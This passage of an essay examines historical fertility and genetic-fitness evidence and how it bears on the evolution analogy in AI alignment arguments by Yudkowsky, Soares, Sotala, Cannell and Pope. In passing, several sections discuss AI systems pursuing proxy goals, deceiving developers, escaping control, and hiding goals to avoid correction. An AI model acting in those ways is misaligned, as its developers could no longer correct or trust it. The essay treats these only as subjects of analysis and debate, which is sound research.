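A bride's age could distort the comparison too. Girls in their mid-teens often take longer to conceive than women in their twenties, but they have more years of marriage ahead of them. Without an adjustment for age, some brides who seemed moderately fecund would have had more descendants because they married young. A husband's absence can also delay conception, and a bride who is already pregnant makes a couple look extremely fecund unless researchers exclude births too soon after the wedding.

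Migration could also bias the results. If the children of large families were more likely to leave Quebec for lack of land, their descendants would be missing from the registers, and high fecundity would seem to leave fewer descendants than it did. Researchers could still use the genealogies to trace those who moved to new parishes within the colony, where land was plentiful.

It is also unclear how the best level of fecundity compared with the average. A working paper with the same title, *Human genealogy reveals a selective advantage to moderate fecundity*, puts the best level above the population average but says that natural selection was reducing fecundity. These statements conflict if "level" means fecundity, because selection should then have raised fecundity, but they would agree if "level" means the length of the delay, since a longer delay means lower fecundity.

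### Why counts over one and several generations can disagree

A small advantage in surviving children can disappear in the next generation. In the following invented example, a fast couple has 10 percent more surviving children than a moderate couple, but each of the fast couple's children has a slightly smaller family than the moderate couple's children do.

| Average number | Fast couple | Moderate couple |
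|---|---|---|
| Surviving children | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Surviving children of each child | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Grandchildren | 19.8 | 21.0 |
| Surviving children of each grandchild | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Great-grandchildren | 79 | 84 |

The moderate couple has fewer children but more grandchildren, and it stays ahead even though all the grandchildren do equally well. Counting grandchildren would be enough to detect this. Researchers would need to follow families for longer if the disadvantage of having more children appeared later, for instance if land ran out only after the farm had been divided twice.

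Large families can also have an advantage that grows over generations. *Matrilineal Fertility Inheritance Detected in Hunter–Gatherer Populations* examined genetic family trees in the female line. If women from large families tend to have large families themselves, some branches of the tree become much bigger than others. The study found this pattern among foragers but much less among food producers. Among foragers, counting surviving children may therefore understate the benefit of many births, as Draper and Hames's results for the !Kung also suggest.

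The more generations researchers follow, the more the result depends on events unrelated to the first couple's births, such as an epidemic or a great-grandson's move to empty land. Counting by generation also ignores timing, which matters in a growing population. If the descendants of couples who reproduced faster reached the fourth generation sooner, a simple count of that generation would underrate those couples' success.

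A useful compromise is to count the children who go on to have children themselves, which is what "effective family size" usually means. This count reflects losses from early death and failure to marry. *The effective family size of immigrant founders predicts their long-term demographic outcome* also follows the descendants of Quebec settlers, into the twentieth century. Its finding is compatible with Galor and Klemp's, because a couple can have the most surviving children without having the most who marry.

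### When having fewer children counts as a divergence

If women who limit their births have fewer surviving children than similar women who do not, this is evidence, though not proof, that limiting births does not serve genetic fitness. The evidence is fairly strong where families have little to pass on, because siblings there rarely reduce one another's chances of having children. Where sons divide land or livestock, researchers need to count at least the grandchildren before drawing the same conclusion.

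If hunger or illness kept a woman from having more children, then having fewer descendants, even over several generations, would not be a case of fertility control working against genetic fitness. Similarly, the Quebec result concerns couples' capacity to conceive, so it does not show that a highly fecund couple could have gained descendants by deliberately having fewer births.

Moderate fecundity did not mean a small family either. *Early and adult life environmental effects on reproductive performance in preindustrial women* covers 3,959 Quebec women born between 1640 and 1729. They had 33,878 children, of whom 19,865 reached adulthood, or about 8.6 births and five adult children per woman, although the sample included only women who had moved to another parish and had not remarried. If a couple in such a population had raised only two children to adulthood, each child would have needed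 two and a half times as many surviving children as the average adult child from a family of five to give the couple the same number of grandchildren.

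## How the evidence is used in the argument about AI

Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it to score better on some measure, such as people's ratings of its answers. Writers on AI safety often compare this with natural selection, which spread the genes of people who left more descendants and so favoured genetic fitness. People who felt hunger, lust, ambition and affection for children had more surviving offspring in the conditions of the time, so selection favoured those feelings, but it did not make people want descendants as such. Conditions then changed, and many people now use contraception to have sex without having children. By the same reasoning, an AI system might score well in training because it pursues a goal that happens to go along with high scores, and it might keep pursuing that goal after it stops leading to what the developers intended.

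In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Nate Soares distinguishes two claims that people tend to confuse. The first, which he hopes nobody disputes, is that humans do not aim at genetic fitness and regularly give up some of it for other things. The second is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI system valued goodness only in the way humans value fitness. The history of fertility control is mainly relevant to the first claim, and to when people began to give up fitness.

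### Yudkowsky's claim that the break came late

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known claim about timing in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that highly capable AI would kill everyone. In its fifteenth item, he says that humans continued to serve fitness when they took up farming, about 40,000 years into what he treats as a 50,000-year rise of modern humans. He argues that they stopped when a lot of new technology, including contraception, arrived very quickly compared with the pace of natural selection. People also began to reflect on themselves more and to take more of their aims from culture. Many of the conditions that had tied their desires to fitness therefore failed at about the same time.

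Yudkowsky does not date the burst. If it began around 1800, more than 99 percent of the 50,000 years had passed by then. An observer visiting once every thousand years would have noticed nothing wrong until the last visit.

The timing of humans' departure from genetic fitness matters because developers can test weaker AI systems before they build stronger ones. Yudkowsky thinks that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the failure. Developers would have to find the faults in weaker systems, but some faults may not appear there. A system cannot deceive its developers until it understands them well enough, or escape their control until it has a chance to. Similarly, no couple could take a contraceptive pill before it was invented. If humans showed no sign of departing from fitness until very late, good behaviour in weak AI systems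 may reveal little about strong ones, whereas early and frequent departures would give developers more reason to hope for a warning.

Yudkowsky also argues that abilities carry over to new conditions better than goals do, because reality corrects false beliefs. A hunter who is wrong about where the animals are finds no food. Nothing similar corrects a desire that only tends to lead to children, as long as it still does.

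The anthropological cases partly support Yudkowsky's timing. The four-year birth interval of foraging !Kung women was close to the best available for genetic fitness, and Agta mothers who settled down had more surviving children than mobile ones. But even without modern contraception, some rich Romans chose to have no children, and villagers in eastern Japan in the eighteenth century raised only two or three. If these were departures from fitness, a burst of new technology did not cause them. They would still fall within the last 5 percent of his 50,000 years, so they are stronger evidence against a single burst than against a late departure from fitness.

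### Sotala's reply

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala objects to both the biology and the history in this argument.

He objects on biological grounds that selection never trained humans on fitness. It favours particular traits, and which ones it favours keeps changing. Dark moths became common in England when soot blackened the cities, and light ones returned when the air cleared. Some bacteria gain by producing a toxin and its antidote, until all their surviving rivals are immune and making either one wastes energy.

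Sotala uses the example of a breeder who likes light-coloured moths to illustrate what fitness measures. The breeder starts with 100 moths in which 60 percent of the copies of a colour gene are the light variant. He breeds all the light moths, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones, and each of these passes on 100 copies of the gene. Each original copy of the light variant leaves 45 copies on average, and each copy of the dark variant leaves 32.5. The light variant has higher fitness and its share rises to 67.5 percent, but the breeder was selecting for colour. Sotala argues that the equations are the same when birds select the moths.

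On this view, we should expect people to aim at the specific things selection favoured, such as caring for their children, and most still do. Training an AI system on one constant goal is more like selecting people for caring for their children than like selecting them for fitness. Sotala therefore thinks that human history, if it shows anything about AI, is weak evidence that trained goals persist as a system's abilities grow.

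He objects on historical grounds to three assumptions he finds in Yudkowsky's fifteenth item: that effective birth control is recent, that people had children mainly because they wanted sex, and that putting other things ahead of children is new. He replies that infanticide is old and that parents can also kill a baby by neglecting it, so sex alone was never enough to produce surviving children unless parents also wanted to keep them alive. His examples, taken from the book *The Anthropology of Childhood*, include the killing of Ache and Ayoreo children and a rule among the Tapirapé of central Brazil that limited families to three children.

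According to the same book, foragers want smaller families than farmers, whose children soon start to work and so are a burden for less time. Sotala concludes that humans evolved a way of weighing children against other desires, which gives different answers in different conditions, and he thinks people still use it. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning modern people to forager-like ways. If so, the same weighing produces low birth rates in such conditions, and contraception merely helps people get around farming societies' taboos on infanticide. He also cites a 2022 survey in which 22 percent of people neither had nor wanted children, so 78 percent either had or wanted them.

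### Testing his history against the cases

Sotala is right that people killed unwanted children long before modern contraception, but his examples are weak evidence that foragers wanted small families. The Ache often killed orphans and other older children, but Ache women averaged about eight births. Some young Ayoreo women buried the babies from their early unions but raised those from a later marriage. The Tapirapé limit is a rule, so we cannot tell from it how many children couples bore or how many survived. Among the !Kung, infanticide was rare.

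Infanticide is also a poor substitute for contraception. One commenter on Sotala's post objected that pregnancy is dangerous and takes a lot of energy, so a woman who kills a newborn has already borne much of the burden of having it. Another thought this exaggerated the danger and cited a German midwife who recorded one maternal death in 350 births. At that rate, a woman with eight births would have about a 2 percent chance of dying in one of them. Even if the mother survives, infanticide is an inefficient way to limit a family, as it was in Tokugawa Japan. Reliable contraception was therefore a much bigger change than Sotala's comparison suggests, which favours Yudkowsky's argument.

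Intensive farmers have more births than foragers, as Sotala expects, but only about one more per woman on average. A smaller family also isn't evidence that anyone wanted one. The long interval between !Kung births resulted mostly from nursing and limited energy, while the Japanese villagers who deliberately kept their families small were farmers.

A return to forager-like ways cannot by itself explain modern birth rates. Even the !Kung, whose fertility was low for foragers, had more than four births per woman, and their population was not shrinking. Another commenter also pointed out that forager societies did not have the below-replacement fertility now common in industrial countries. Something else, such as easy contraception or long schooling, must help explain families with one or two children.

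The claim that people still weigh the same motives fits the reasons they have given. !Kung women complained of backache, Netsilik parents wanted sons to support them, and rich Romans feared dividing their estates. But the claim is hard to test, because if weighing these motives can lead to ten births among the Dogon and two or three children in eastern Japan, it could lead to almost any number. To make the claim convincing, researchers would have to use it to predict family size from local conditions in advance. Even that would not show that people's choices had continued to serve genetic fitness, because weighing the same motives could serve fitness in one setting and reduce it in another.

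### Old drives and new options

In the main reply in the comments on Sotala's post, leogao agrees that people still have the drives that selection favoured, but says that the argument about AI was never based on the assumption that they had lost them. Those drives spread because they led to surviving children, and when people's options change, the same drives can lead to something else.

Some drives leave more room for this than others. Breathing is little more than a fixed behaviour, whereas curiosity and the fear of death leave people to work out what to do. Leogao's example is the eradication of smallpox. People had always feared death and cared about others, but these motives could not lead to vaccination campaigns until people understood disease. To an outsider, it might have looked as if humans had suddenly acquired a new drive to wipe out diseases. An AI system with similarly abstract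 goals could change its behaviour just as abruptly, even though its goals stayed the same.

Sotala accepts much of this. In his replies, he agrees with a weak version of the argument, in which a goal may have different effects in new conditions but nobody knows how different. He rejects a strong version, in which human history shows that a trained system will by default depart from its intended goal almost beyond recognition. He argues that people of the distant past would recognise most of what modern people want. For example, they would have understood a story about sorcerers who destroyed a disease, even if they could not follow the details. Leogao thinks the weak version is enough reason to worry about AI.

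Another comment on the post challenges the claim that selection had no constant target. Animals that move from a cold place to a warm one come under selection for shorter fur, but one can also say that selection always favoured the rule "grow long fur if it is cold and short fur if it is not". "Rear a child if you can feed it" could be a similar constant rule. The commenter adds that aiming at fitness would take more brainpower than following simpler rules that usually work. Training an AI system on human values would likewise produce whatever simple goal matched those values in the training data. If this is right, keeping the training goal constant gives less protection than Sotala hopes.

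### Wanting children without wanting genes

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *A lot of people want kids*, on the book's website, they answer the objection that people's love of children shows that humans are aligned with natural selection. They reply that people care about proxies such as sex, status, friendship and family, and hardly at all about genes. They point out that sperm banks have to pay donors, although a man who wanted to spread his genes should be willing to pay to donate.

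Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery. The child would keep the same personality, become immune to every illness and live longer. They expect that most parents would eventually welcome the treatment once it had proved safe, even though it would stop them from passing on their genes.

This is a good argument about motive. Foragers knew nothing of genes, so they cannot have wanted to spread them. By this standard, humans never aimed at genetic fitness. But Yudkowsky and Soares also say that the proxies diverged from fitness only recently. That claim is about outcomes, so supporting it requires counts of descendants.

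Some of the historical evidence used in the argument about AI is less convincing. One claim is that most tyrants did not try to have thousands of children, but powerful men may still have used their position to have many, as Betzig argued about Roman masters and their slaves. Another is that humanity has accepted every technology that gave people more of what they like, including sex without reproduction, but individual societies have not always done so. The Dogon, for example, had no demand for contraceptives when Strassmann studied them.

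### Different measures of success

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell measures humans' evolutionary success by the size of their population. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI system's abilities during which its good behaviour fails to carry over. Cannell argues that humans went through such a leap successfully, since by this measure they have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species. If intelligence usually destroyed fitness, he would expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that had died out. He concedes that if humans had been one of those species, they would not be here to discuss it.

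Cannell also says that devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old, and that people have probably always known some form of birth control. He cites no source for this. If it is true, knowing about birth control was not enough to make people stop having children. But the drugs that Soranus recommended in Rome probably had little effect on family size, so early knowledge is a poor guide to what people would have done with a reliable method.

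A commenter objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, whatever happens to the total population. If couples who carry a gene have 1.8 surviving children on average and other couples have 1.6, the gene spreads while the population shrinks. A population can also grow quickly while many of its members have fewer descendants than they could, so the existence of billions of humans does not rule out widespread failure to maximise genetic fitness.

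Much of the disagreement comes from these different measures.

| Measure | Who relies on it | Have humans departed from fitness? |
|---|---|---|
| What people want | Yudkowsky and Soares | They never aimed at it |
| Whether people keep the motives that selection favoured | Sotala | Mostly not |
| Descendants compared with what the same people could have had | Most of the anthropological tests | Perhaps in some early cases, and widely in industrial countries |
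| Number of humans | Cannell | No |

Quintin Pope raises a different problem in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). He accepts that human values hardly match genetic fitness, but he denies that selection trained people in one environment and then moved them to another. Each brain learns throughout its life from its own rewards, so a forager and a modern office worker are two separately trained systems, not one system that behaves differently in a new place. Large families returned in eastern Japan much too fast for genetic change to be the cause, which fits this view. But the forager and the office worker inherit similar dispositions to find some things rewarding, so comparing them can still show how inherited motives produce different results in different settings.

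Pope also suggests why human behaviour changed so quickly after such a long time. At two updates a second, a brain makes more than a billion updates in 20 years, while selection makes one per generation. Before culture, everything an individual learned died with it. He calculates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution, even if people pass on only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns. He expects no change this abrupt in AI, because developers do not put nearly all their computing power into learning and then discard the results.

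A contribution from 2026 applies evolutionary reasoning directly to AI systems that design their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) finds that long-run success depends on what it calls the lineage exponent, which reflects how well a system's later descendants do at designing successful descendants of their own. It is the long-run geometric mean of the descendants' average fitness in each generation. Over two generations with average fitness *f*₁ and *f*₂, the corresponding calculation is

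growth per generation = √(*f*₁ × *f*₂)

A lineage with an average fitness of 2 in each of two generations grows fourfold. A lineage with an average fitness of 3.5 in the first generation and 0.5 in the second has the same arithmetic mean but grows only 1.75-fold. As with the Quebec families, the most successful parents in the first generation may not have the most descendants later. The theory does not cover whether humans departed from fitness, but it shows that the choice between immediate and long-run success also matters for AI.

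### Limits of the comparison

Yudkowsky stresses that human evolution is the only known case in which an optimisation process produced general intelligence. This makes it relevant to AI, but with only one case it is impossible to tell which features would recur. The late divergence between human behaviour and genetic fitness therefore does not establish that such divergences usually come late.

Selection acted only on who survived and reproduced. There was also no observer to ask people what they wanted or correct a motive before it caused harm. Long before modern contraception, someone who asked !Kung women about birth spacing would have heard about backache rather than descendants. An experimenter could even have given a few couples a reliable contraceptive and watched what they did. AI developers can run tests of this kind, and Yudkowsky agrees that provoking a problem early could help.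 But he thinks they would have to foresee every really dangerous problem, reproduce it in a weaker system and find a solution that still worked in a stronger one.

In another respect, AI systems may be harder to study than foragers, because foragers had no reason to hide their motives from natural selection. But people do hide things from those who might judge them, as some Ayoreo did when anthropologists asked about infanticide. An AI system might hide its goals if it knew that its developers would change them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* finds that if real usefulness and deception both help a system to reproduce, systems will evolve both. It tentatively recommends basing reproduction on performance in a well-defined task rather than on human judgement.

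Researchers can now also study the behaviour of AI systems directly, without relying on a comparison with human evolution.
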